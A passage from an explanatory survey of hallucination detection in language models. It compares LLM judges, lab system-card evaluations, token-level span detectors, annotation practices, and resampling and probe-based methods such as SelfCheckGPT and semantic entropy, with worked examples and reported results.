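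Reasoning helped mostly by reducing false alarms. On texts with no labelled hallucination, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.67. Such a text scores 1 if the judge flags nothing and 0 otherwise, so the share of these texts in which the model flagged something fell from 87% to 33%. GPT-5-mini followed a similar pattern. Its precision rose or held steady on all nine datasets, while its recall rose on some and fell on others. On descriptions written from structured data, its precision rose from 0.27 to 0.51 and its recall only from 0.58 to 0.64. OLMo, by contrast, rarely flagged anything without reasoning, and with reasoning its score on texts that contained hallucinations rose from 0.28 to 0.39.

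Reasoning helped in fifteen of the eighteen model-task pairs in Huang and Lane's results, although they write that it helped every model on every task. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B got slightly worse on biographies and translations, and OLMo's score fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on answers based on a supplied passage. ClearCheck, the trained verifier described earlier, gained nothing from reasoning before its verdict, probably because it had already learned the task from thousands of examples.

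The last column of the table shows the effect of automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program tries different instructions and worked examples and keeps those that score best on a small labelled set. Average scores barely changed, but scores on individual tasks changed a lot. OLMo's score rose from 0.539 to 0.790 on answers based on a supplied passage and fell from 0.495 to 0.360 on descriptions of structured data. All three judges got worse on open questions. The optimiser had only five examples from each dataset and task, and Huang and Lane conclude that it fitted the prompt too closely to them. A few hundred labelled examples of a single task might give better results.

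### How laboratories grade their own models

AI companies use judges to produce the hallucination rates in their *system cards*, the safety reports published with new models. For the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI used a judge with web access to check responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The judge extracted factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. By this measure, the share of claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, the company's previous reasoning model.

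To check the judge, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the judge had extracted. They agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. Staff then inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more errors correctly than the people had. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims were true. If the judge and the reviewers had each marked 90% of claims as true at random, they would have agreed on 82%. The figure also doesn't cover errors in claims that the judge did not extract, because the reviewers never saw those claims.

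A second test in the same card used public prompts and o3 as the judge. o3 listed the relevant factual claims in each response, then checked them in batches of ten by searching the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Because o3 graded both models' answers, any bias toward its own would have made the gap look smaller.

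OpenAI has since changed how it tests for hallucinations. The GPT-5.2 card of December 2025 still describes a judge with web access and prompts that OpenAI calls representative. The GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead use conversations in which users had reported a factual error. They measure whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such difficult cases are much higher than in normal use.

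The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card does not name the judge or give its rate of agreement with people, and we can't assume that the 75% agreement measured for the GPT-5 judge applies here. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The GPT-5.6 card includes a separate forecast of how the model would behave in ChatGPT. OpenAI discounted the forecast's result for fabricated facts, partly because the judge for that category had lower precision.

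#### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind publishes more detail about its judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced its FACTS Grounding test, which has 1,719 prompts. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request written by a person, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Judges decide whether the document supports every claim in the response that needs support.

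The first version used three judges from different companies: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's score was the average share of its responses that the three judges passed. A model could have scored well by giving short, vague answers, so the judges also checked whether each response addressed the request. The team disqualified a response only if all three judges rejected it on this check. Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

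*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and compares their judgments with human ratings of 320 responses. The reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses flagged (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | F1 on ungrounded responses |
|---|---|---|---|
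| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 0.46 |

The judges' F1 scores are not much higher than the 0.35 that flagging every response would give. More than half of their flags were wrong according to the human ratings. People rated 79% of these responses as grounded, while GPT-5 passed 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77%. Leaderboard scores are therefore poor estimates of how often a model's answers are fully supported, even if they rank the models correctly. Both judges date from 2025, and a current model might do better.

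### Objections to judges, and the remedies tried

The best-documented problem is that a judge's verdicts depend on the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of their judges. When the prompt asked for a single verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the grounded ones. When the prompt asked for a label, a reason and an excerpt for every sentence, it passed only 32% of the ungrounded responses but wrongly flagged 17% of the grounded ones. Adding an instruction to double-check reduced the misses to 18% but raised the false alarms to 39%.

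Newer judges are also sensitive to small changes in their prompts. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the same 320 responses with the old FACTS prompt and with a slightly modified one. It passed 88% of them with the old prompt and 64% with the modified one. A laboratory that changed its judge's prompt between two system cards could therefore report a large change in hallucination rate even if its models had not changed.

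The usual remedy is to test several prompts against human labels and keep the best. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, GPT-4o's macro-F1 ranged from 47 with the worst prompt to 70 with the best. The choice of prompt does not transfer well between judges. The sentence-by-sentence prompt was the best of the seven for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 56 with it, compared with 70 with its own best prompt. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* also found that the best prompt depends heavily on the model, so users need to repeat the selection whenever they replace the judge.

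Judges may also rate their own outputs too highly. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, though part of that gap could reflect real differences in quality. To dilute the effect, the researchers averaged the scores of judges from three companies. If only one of the three judges is biased towards a given model, a bonus of about three points shrinks to about one. The second version has only two judges, so half of any such bonus would remain, and models from companies without a judge on the panel would get none. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third of fifteen models on grounding, behind another Gemini model. They may deserve those places, but confirming that would require human ratings of the same responses.

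Verdicts can also shift for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) asked judges to choose between pairs of answers and added superficial cues, such as an answer's origin or date. The judges often changed their verdicts and seldom mentioned the cue in their explanations. The shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual explanations, which is mildly encouraging for hallucination detection. Removing names, dates and other labels that the judge doesn't need is a sensible precaution. Judges can also favour longer answers or respond to the order in which items appear. To counter this, *HalluScan* gives its judge explicit criteria for each rating and shuffles the claims. Shuffling stops the order from consistently favouring the same claims, but the order can still affect any single verdict.

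Judges often disagree about the same answers. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, they passed between 50% and 69% of the responses that o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave to the public prompts. However, combining each judge's ranking produced the same order of models as averaging the scores. Cheng and colleagues report similar stability in a related test that compares short answers with a known correct one. They average three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel of models from three companies gave the same ranking. This result does not show that one judge is enough for checking a long response against a document, which is much harder than comparing two short answers.

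Finally, judges need more computation than trained verifiers, and the remedies above multiply it. The documents in FACTS Grounding average 2,500 tokens. To score one model, the two judges have to process about 8.6 million tokens of source text, not counting the responses, the reasoning and the check for evasive answers. Using a single judge halves that number, and Qwen3-4B's results suggest that a small reasoning model may be adequate. Checking claims in batches also reduces the work. With OpenAI's batches of ten, a response containing 30 claims takes four runs of the judge, one to list the claims and three to check them, compared with 31 if each claim is checked separately. However, a mistake about one claim can influence the verdicts on later claims in the same batch.

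## Marking the unsupported words

When a detector judges a whole claim or sentence, the reader still has to find the wrong words. Token-level labels let a program highlight them.

Let *x* be the source, together with any question the user asked, and let *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ be the tokens of the generated text. A detector computes a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token, and a higher score means that the token is more likely to be hallucinated. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turn the scores into spans as follows:

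1. Choose a threshold *β*. Label token *i* as 1 if *s*ᵢ > *β*, and as 0 otherwise.
2. Group neighbouring tokens labelled 1.
3. Join the tokens in each group back into text. Each group is one span.

Suppose that each word of the clinic text is a token, and that a detector scores "in" (before "Leeds") at 0.71, "Leeds" at 0.94, "241" at 0.97, "few" at 0.38 and every other word below 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the third, fourth and sixth words get the label 1, which gives the spans "in Leeds" and "241". With a threshold of 0.3, "few" becomes a third span. This grouping rule is crude because it merges separate errors that are adjacent, and splits a long error in two if a single word in the middle gets a low score.

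### Scoring every token in one pass

An *encoder* is a language model that reads a whole text and computes a list of numbers for each token, instead of writing new text. These numbers reflect the words on both sides of the token, whereas a generator works only from the words that come before. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built a detector on an encoder called ModernBERT. It works like this:

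1. Join the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. Run the encoder over the sequence once.
3. For each answer token, pass its list of numbers through a small added layer to get *p*ᵢ, the probability that the token is hallucinated.
4. Flag the tokens above 0.5 and merge neighbours into spans.

To train the detector, Kovács and Recski used answers in which people had marked the hallucinated words. Training minimises the *cross-entropy* between the predictions and those labels:

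> *L* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Here *y*ᵢ is the human label, and the sum runs over the *n* tokens of the answer. If the label for "241" is 1 and the detector gives it a probability of 0.9, the token adds 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.1 would add 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. Source and question tokens have no labels, and the loss skips them. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025), a Turkish version, also skips the filler tokens that make texts equal in length.

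The labelled answers came from a corpus of almost 18,000 responses that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAGTruth*. Six language models wrote the responses using passages that answer a question, data about a restaurant or bar, or a news article to summarise. The table gives F1 on the corpus's test set for detecting whether a response contains any hallucination and for marking which characters are hallucinated.

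| Detector | F1 on responses | F1 on marked characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with a prompt | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect, 150 million parameters | 76.1 | 55.4 |
| LettuceDetect, 396 million parameters | 79.2 | 58.9 |

The larger LettuceDetect is about a thirtieth the size of the Llama model and performs at least as well. It checks 30 to 60 examples a second on one GPU. Its lead in character-level detection is less certain than it looks in the table, because the RAGTruth team had not published their code for that score and Kovács and Recski had to write their own. GPT-4-turbo is also an old model, and it marked far too much text as unsupported, with a character-level precision of 18.4%.

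All four detectors are much better at recognizing that a response contains an error than at marking where it is. Errors are hardest to mark in summaries, where the larger LettuceDetect found only 35% of the hallucinated characters, compared with 62% in answers to questions.

### Writing out the errors, or rewriting the text

The Llama model in the table, trained by Niu and colleagues, instead reads the source and the response and then writes out the faulty passages. For the clinic text, the correct output would be "in Leeds" and "241". A program then has to find those passages in the response, which fails if the model changed something while copying. Min and colleagues measured how accurately four language models copied errors out of mathematical solutions. On average, only 64% of the copied passages matched the original exactly, and the rate ranged from 27% for a small DeepSeek model to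 96% for GPT-4.1. Formulas are easy to miscopy, so ordinary prose would probably cause less trouble. An encoder avoids the problem because each of its scores already belongs to a token.

A model that generates text can do more than locate errors, however. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) presents FAVA, which checks text against world knowledge. A search component retrieves five passages from Wikipedia. A model with 7 billion parameters then copies out the text, marks words for deletion, inserts corrections where it can, and labels each error as one of six types.

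| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity | He was born on June 12 (it was June 24) |
| Relation | He acquired the club PSG (the club acquired him) |
| Contradictory sentence | He was never captain of Argentina |
| Invented | He is known for his "airplane kick" |
| Subjective | He is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | He enjoys singing for his family |

A small edit can often repair an entity or relation error, while the other four types usually require deleting a phrase or a whole sentence. Given the clinic's record as evidence, FAVA should label "241" an entity error and replace it with "214", and label "in Leeds" unverifiable and mark it for deletion.

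Mishra and colleagues considered span boundaries too subjective for automatic scoring, so they tested whether FAVA found the right types of error in each sentence. Its average F1 over the six types was 48.1 on one generator's text and 47.2 on another's. GPT-4 scored 34.2 and 42.5, but it did not get the Wikipedia passages FAVA used, because supplying them cost too much. FAVA's advantage over GPT-4 could therefore come from its training, the passages or both. ChatGPT had the passages and scored 24.4 and 27.8, which suggests that the training matters. FAVA was weak on invented and unverifiable statements, since five passages are rarely enough to establish that something does not exist.

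### Labels from human annotators

All of these detectors depend on labelled text, and labelling words is harder than labelling sentences. Zhou and colleagues gave machine translations of patents and COVID-19 texts to three bilingual annotators. Each annotator decided whether a sentence was incomprehensible, faithful or hallucinated, then tagged the unfaithful tokens if it was hallucinated. The majority decided the final labels. Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was about 0.67 for sentences and 0.56 for tokens. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the annotators had trouble telling hallucinations from bad grammar and did not always understand the patents.

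Careful annotators can also disagree about a simple text. Two of them might mark the clinic example like this:

| Word | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| clinic | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | **1** |
| Leeds | 1 | 1 |
| treated | 0 | 0 |
| 241 | 1 | 1 |
| patients | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| March | 0 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| few | 0 | **1** |
| were | 0 | 0 |
| readmitted | 0 | 0 |

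Annotators A and B differ about the first "in" because A marks the smallest wrong unit and B marks the phrase an editor would delete. They also read the ambiguous "few" differently. A written rule could settle where a span starts, but not what "few" means. They agree on 11 of the 13 words, but both marked only two of the four words that at least one of them marked. Fleiss's kappa is 0.57, about the same as in Zhou and colleagues' data, even though both annotators would say the sentence contains a hallucination.

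Sometimes an error has no single location. In one RAGTruth example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Either changing the numbers or deleting the words about pictures would fix the error. The annotators marked the whole phrase, including the parts that are fine on their own.

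For RAGTruth, two annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects labelled each response and sorted the errors into four types. A third review followed if they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with the kappa values above.

| Type | Source | Generated text |
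|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The restaurant does not take reservations | It takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | It is hard to find a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | The happy hour is amazing | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

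The difference between evident and subtle hallucinations is small, since an invented delivery service counts as evident but invented opening hours count as subtle. Kovács and Recski ignored these types and trained LettuceDetect on labels of 0 and 1.

Two labelling rules had large effects on the corpus. The first counts content that the source does not mention as a hallucination, even if it may be true. An extra tag, which covers 13.5% of the 14,289 spans, lets users exclude such content. The second treats empty fields in the data about restaurants and bars as "unknown", so the annotators marked a hallucination if the wifi field was empty and the generated text said there was no wifi. This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 spans that they marked in GPT-4's descriptions, and reading empty fields as "no" would have cut that count by more than half.

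Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition on finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages, had several people mark each text and records their disagreements instead of resolving them all. The dataset catalogue ODESIA (2025) lists "hard" and "soft" labels for characters, and each annotator's identity. A hard label is a yes or no, and a soft label is the share of annotators who marked the character. If only A and B had labelled the clinic text, "few" would have a soft label of 0.5 and "241" a soft label of 1. A detector trained on soft labels can learn that some words are disputed.

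### Errors made to order

Human labels are expensive, so some teams start from correct text and insert the errors themselves. They then know where the errors are. Zhou and colleagues made their training data this way:

1. Take a correct translation or summary and remove or replace some of its words.
2. Have BART, a model trained to repair damaged text, fill the gaps without seeing the source.
3. Compare the result with the original, and label as hallucinated every word that would have to be deleted or replaced to restore it.

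If BART turned "The clinic treated 214 patients" into "The clinic treated 90 patients", "90" would get the label 1. If it replaced "treated" with "saw", "saw" would also get a 1, although nothing is wrong with it. Zhou and colleagues accept some wrong labels because the method gives them unlimited labeled data.

Their detector reached an average F1 of about 0.6 without any human labels for training. By F1, it did better than flagging every token on translations, but not on summaries. In the translations, 11% and 18% of the tokens from the two systems tested were hallucinated. Flagging every token would have scored 0.20 and 0.31, and the detector scored 0.42 and 0.66. In the summaries, 38% to 53% of the tokens were hallucinated, depending on the summariser. Flagging every token would have scored between 0.55 and 0.69, and the detector scored between 0.55 and 0.66.

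HADES, a 2022 dataset, also starts with altered text. Its makers changed words in passages from English Wikipedia and had crowd workers check whether the changes were hallucinations, which produced about 11,000 examples. Detectors trained on HADES work without a reference text, as the survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) explains. They have to rely on general knowledge and on contradictions within the passage. They could catch an impossible date, but not the "241" in the clinic text, which is as plausible as "214" without the source.

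Language models can insert more varied errors. Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 add errors of each of FAVA's six types to passages based on Wikipedia, then trained FAVA to undo the edits. The 35,074 examples cost about $3,000. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used a language model to write token-labelled hallucinated answers in Danish and Icelandic, which LettuceDetect had not covered.

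Niu and colleagues object that inserted errors can differ substantially from those that generators make on their own. A detector might learn to recognise patterns typical of the model that inserted the errors.

### Errors drawn out by withholding the source

In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) collected natural errors cheaply to build a dataset called PsiloQA. They had GPT-4o write questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. They then put the questions to 24 language models without showing them the passages, so a model asked how many patients the clinic treated in March would have to guess or decline. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the correct answer, and put tags around the wrong words.

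The team discarded answers in which GPT-4o had changed the text while tagging it, along with refusals, matters of opinion and questions that made no sense without the passage. About 70,000 examples remained. Labelling with GPT-4o cost $535, less than a cent per example. By the team's rough estimate, human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost $3,000, about 50 cents per response.

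To check GPT-4o's markings, three people marked 100 of the English answers. Agreement between two markings is the number of characters they share divided by the number that either one includes. Pairs of people averaged 76.8%, and GPT-4o scored 71.0% against all the text that any of the three had marked. So GPT-4o agrees with people nearly as much as they agree with each other, at least on short factual answers in English. The team did not run this check in the other 13 languages. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and the correct answers, so if it misread a passage, the mistake could affect the questions, the answers and the markings.

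Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT, a multilingual encoder with 307 million parameters, on these labels. It scored 70.7% on the English test set by the same overlap measure. Qwen2.5-32B, a general model about a hundred times larger, scored 40.0% with three worked examples in its prompt. mmBERT scored highest of all the methods tested in 12 of the 14 languages. Part of this advantage comes from learning to mark text as GPT-4o does, since GPT-4o also labelled the test set.

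PsiloQA's errors are real, but they come from models guessing from memory, which get different things wrong from models that misread a document in front of them. Most of the errors are short, and an answer typically contains only one. A detector for long summaries therefore needs other examples.

### Repeated critiques by stronger models

In mathematics, there is often no source passage to compare with. A wrong step may follow fluently from a correct one, and the checker has to work through the reasoning. Min and colleagues designed their system, TokenHD, for such text. They had GPT-4o-mini write two solutions to each of a large set of problems, then labelled the solutions as follows:

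1. Four "critic" models each read a solution several times and copy out every passage they find wrong.
2. Another model, o4-mini, corrects copied passages that do not match the solution exactly, in up to three rounds. This raises the share that match to 98%.
3. Every token that overlaps a copied passage gets a 1 for that reading, and the rest get a 0.
4. For each critic, a program averages the labels over the repeated readings.
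5. It then combines the four critics in a weighted average. The weights are those that bring the result closest to the labels of stronger models on a small separate set.

Averaging the labels accounts for uncertainty about where an error starts and ends. Suppose a critic reads the clinic text three times and copies out "241", "241 patients" and "treated 241 patients". The average label is 1 for "241", 0.67 for "patients" and 0.33 for "treated". The detector trains on these fractions, so it learns that the number is the core of the error.

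Fitting the weights, rather than counting all four critics equally, raised the combined labels' F1 against the stronger models' labels from 60.2 to 78.2. The best critic, o4-mini, received a weight of about 0.6. Detectors trained on its labels alone did worse than those trained on the weighted combination, presumably because the other critics caught some errors that it missed.

The team removed solutions with a wrong final answer in which no critic had found a mistake, and those in which no token scored at least 0.5. They used the remaining 49,000 or so to train small models from the Qwen3 family, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, to score every token directly. Most tokens are correct, so a detector could achieve a low loss by giving everything a low score. To prevent this, Min and colleagues weight the two halves of the cross-entropy:

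> *ℓ*ᵢ = −[*w*₁ *a*ᵢ log *s*ᵢ + *w*₀ (1 − *a*ᵢ) log(1 − *s*ᵢ)]

Here *a*ᵢ is the averaged label, *w*₁ is the share of tokens with low labels, and *w*₀ is the share with high labels. If three of the clinic text's 13 words are hallucinated, each hallucinated word has a weight of 10/13 and each of the other ten has a weight of 3/13. Both groups then have the same total weight, 30/13.

The team averaged the markings of GPT-5 and o3 to make the test labels. The table gives results on Math-500, a set of competition problems. The middle column is F1 over the tokens of wrong solutions, and the last is the average share of a correct solution that the detector leaves unflagged.

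| Detector | F1 on wrong solutions | Tokens left unflagged in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.5 | 99.8% |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (critic) | 46.6 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B (critic) | 55.1 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini (critic) | 71.4 | 99.9% |

TokenHD's smallest version beats three of the four critics that supplied its labels, and it needs far less compute because it writes no reasoning. On this test, a larger model mainly reduces false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter version is only one point better at marking errors than the 0.6-billion version, but it flags 1.3% of the tokens in correct solutions instead of 5.2%. TokenHD's scores are also graded, so a user can raise or lower the threshold, whereas critics only flag a passage or leave it unflagged.

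The comparison with the critics is somewhat biased towards TokenHD, because Min and colleagues chose the weights to match the stronger models' labels, and the test treats labels from those same models as correct. Human raters gave the test labels 4.63 out of 5 on mathematics and science, but they were rating existing marks with help from another language model. People marking a solution from scratch might choose different words.

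The written rules allow annotators to mark the same error differently. Under one rule, they mark both an error and any later error that it causes. Under another, for ambiguous steps, they mark the later step only if it adds an independent mistake. If a wrong number carries through ten lines of algebra, one annotator could mark ten spans and another only one.

### The first wrong token is the easiest to detect

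The tokens within a span are not equally easy to catch. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, took the RAGTruth responses of four models with public weights and ran each response through the model that had written it. This gave them the probabilities that the model assigned to every possible next token at each point. From these they computed several measures of uncertainty, including *entropy*:

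> *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over all possible next tokens

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and near zero when one token is almost certain. Snel and Oh grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the span and compared each group with the unmarked tokens. They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the first token of a span, entropy reached nearly 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every measure was only slightly above 0.5. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens were later ones, which these measures barely detect.

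The likely reason is that the generator picks an answer at the start and then continues consistently. Suppose it is about to name a city it was never given, and "Leeds" consists of two tokens, "Lee" and "ds". If four cities are equally likely and each begins with a different token, the entropy at the first token is 2 bits. After "Lee", "ds" might have a probability of 97% and a single alternative 3%, which gives an entropy of only 0.19 bits. The second token therefore has low entropy even though it is just as unsupported as the first.

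Snel and Oh also checked whether tokens simply become more predictable as any passage goes on, but did not find the same pattern in unmarked text. Their result is an average, and the detectability of the first token varied widely within single responses, so high entropy is weak evidence in any one case. The result also depends on where the annotators began each span. In the clinic text, the first hallucinated token is "in" for annotator B and "Leeds" for annotator A.

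The finding concerns the generator's own uncertainty, so LettuceDetect may not have the same weakness. An encoder that processes the source and the whole answer can detect that the source mentions no city and flag both halves of "Leeds". A detector that relies on uncertainty could treat a high score as the possible start of an error and flag the rest of the phrase too. Snel and Oh did not build such a detector, and they suggest that the generator's hidden states may carry a stronger signal than its output probabilities.

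## Using repeated answers and internal states

Most of the detectors described so far use the finished text and any available evidence. Detectors can also use repeated answers or a model's internal states. Many methods that do so need no source, so they can check answers that a chatbot gives from memory.

### Asking the generator again

A generator that has learned a fact well will usually repeat it when asked again, while an invented detail tends to change from one answer to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector on this idea:

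1. Send the generator the same prompt *N* more times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ.
2. For each sentence of the original response, ask a second model whether each new answer supports it.
3. Score the sentence by averaging the verdicts:

> *S* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ₙ

Here *x*ₙ is 0 if new answer *n* supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the second model gives no clear verdict. Suppose a user asks about the clinic without supplying its record, and 5 of 20 new answers support the sentence "The clinic is in Leeds" while the other 15 do not. The sentence then scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

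An entailment model can make the comparison instead of a prompted model. The version that takes the least compute counts how often each word appears in the answers and scores a sentence by its rarest word, without a second model.

The team tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people and other subjects from Wikipedia. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. The table shows how closely each method's scores for whole passages correlated with the annotators' scores.

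| Signal | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B's token probabilities for GPT-3's text | 0.22 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 0.57 |
| 20 new answers, compared by an entailment model | 0.74 |
| 20 new answers, compared by a prompted model | 0.78 |
| Opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article, compared by a prompted model | 0.86 |

Checking against repeated answers worked better than using token probabilities but not as well as checking against a real source. Using 4 new answers instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. GPT-3 made far more errors than current models do, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the method works today.

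### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores individual sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead measure how much the answers to a question differ in meaning:

1. Have the generator answer the question several times, usually ten.
2. Compare each answer with one answer from every existing group. If an entailment model finds that each of the two entails the other, given the question, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
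3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*:

> *SE* = −Σ *p*_c log₂ *p*_c

The standard version weights the answers by the probabilities the generator gave them. The version above only counts the answers, so it also works on closed models, and the team found that it performs about equally well.

Suppose ten answers to "Where is the clinic?" split as follows.

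| Group | Answers | Share | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 7 | 0.7 | 0.360 |
| Bradford | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| York | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.16 bits |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if no two did. Without grouping, "Leeds" and "It's in Leeds" would count as different answers. But in one of the paper's examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, because a year does not entail a date, and wrongly predicted an error. All answers to a question also share one score, so "Leeds", "Bradford" and "York" all get 1.16 bits even if one of them is right.

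Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy without grouping reached 0.691. The team withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The results therefore concern factuality and give little evidence about faithfulness to a supplied document.

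For longer texts, a language model splits the response into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The generator then answers every question three more times, so a biography with 30 claims needs at least 90 extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer answers on average to perform equally well.

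### Falsehoods that the generator repeats

If all ten answers put the clinic in Leeds, they form a single group and the entropy is 0. SelfCheckGPT also gives a score of 0, because every new answer supports the sentence. If the clinic is in York, both methods miss the error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they designed semantic entropy for *confabulations*, errors that vary arbitrarily from one answer to the next, not for misconceptions that a model learned from its training data.

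Such errors are common enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), LLaMA3-8B answered each question ten times, and all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share would be higher if it included errors repeated in slightly different words. In *HACK* (2025), Mistral models produced more hallucinations with high certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. This is unsurprising, since lowering the temperature reduces randomness and makes answers more alike.

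Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error by calling an error self-consistent if 15 new answers all had the same meaning as the original. As models in the Qwen and Llama families got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones did not. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because the team selected errors on which the answers agreed. The finding about model size is more worrying, since it suggests that resampling will detect a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

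Li and colleagues tried to make the generator's errors less uniform by training it on several wordings of each correct answer. On trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.732 to as much as 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.803, so the varied wordings account for only about a third of the gain. Only people who can retrain the generator can use this method.

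### Probing hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as its input a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, each list has 2,048 numbers. Researchers fit a probe like this:

1. Collect responses with labels for whether they contain a hallucination.
2. Run the model over each response and save the hidden state *h* from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the response.
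3. Find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that bring the following probability as close as possible to the labels. The language model itself does not change.

> *p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

If *h* had only three numbers, say 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0. The probability of a hallucination would then be 0.73.

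A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) limit this by compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting the probe. Compression cut the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01.

Tan and colleagues found that probes on the generator's internal states can detect some errors that the generator repeats across answers. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a probe detected these self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for semantic entropy. The probe's AUROC was higher for inconsistent errors, at 0.92.

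### Attention patterns as features

Attention weights, which set how much each token draws on itself and the earlier ones, are another internal signal. A model has many *attention heads*, each with its own weights. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, compute three features for every response token and every head:

- **Average incoming attention:** how much weight the token receives.
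- **Incoming attention entropy:** how evenly that weight is spread over the tokens that give it.
- **Outgoing attention entropy:** how evenly the token spreads its own weight.

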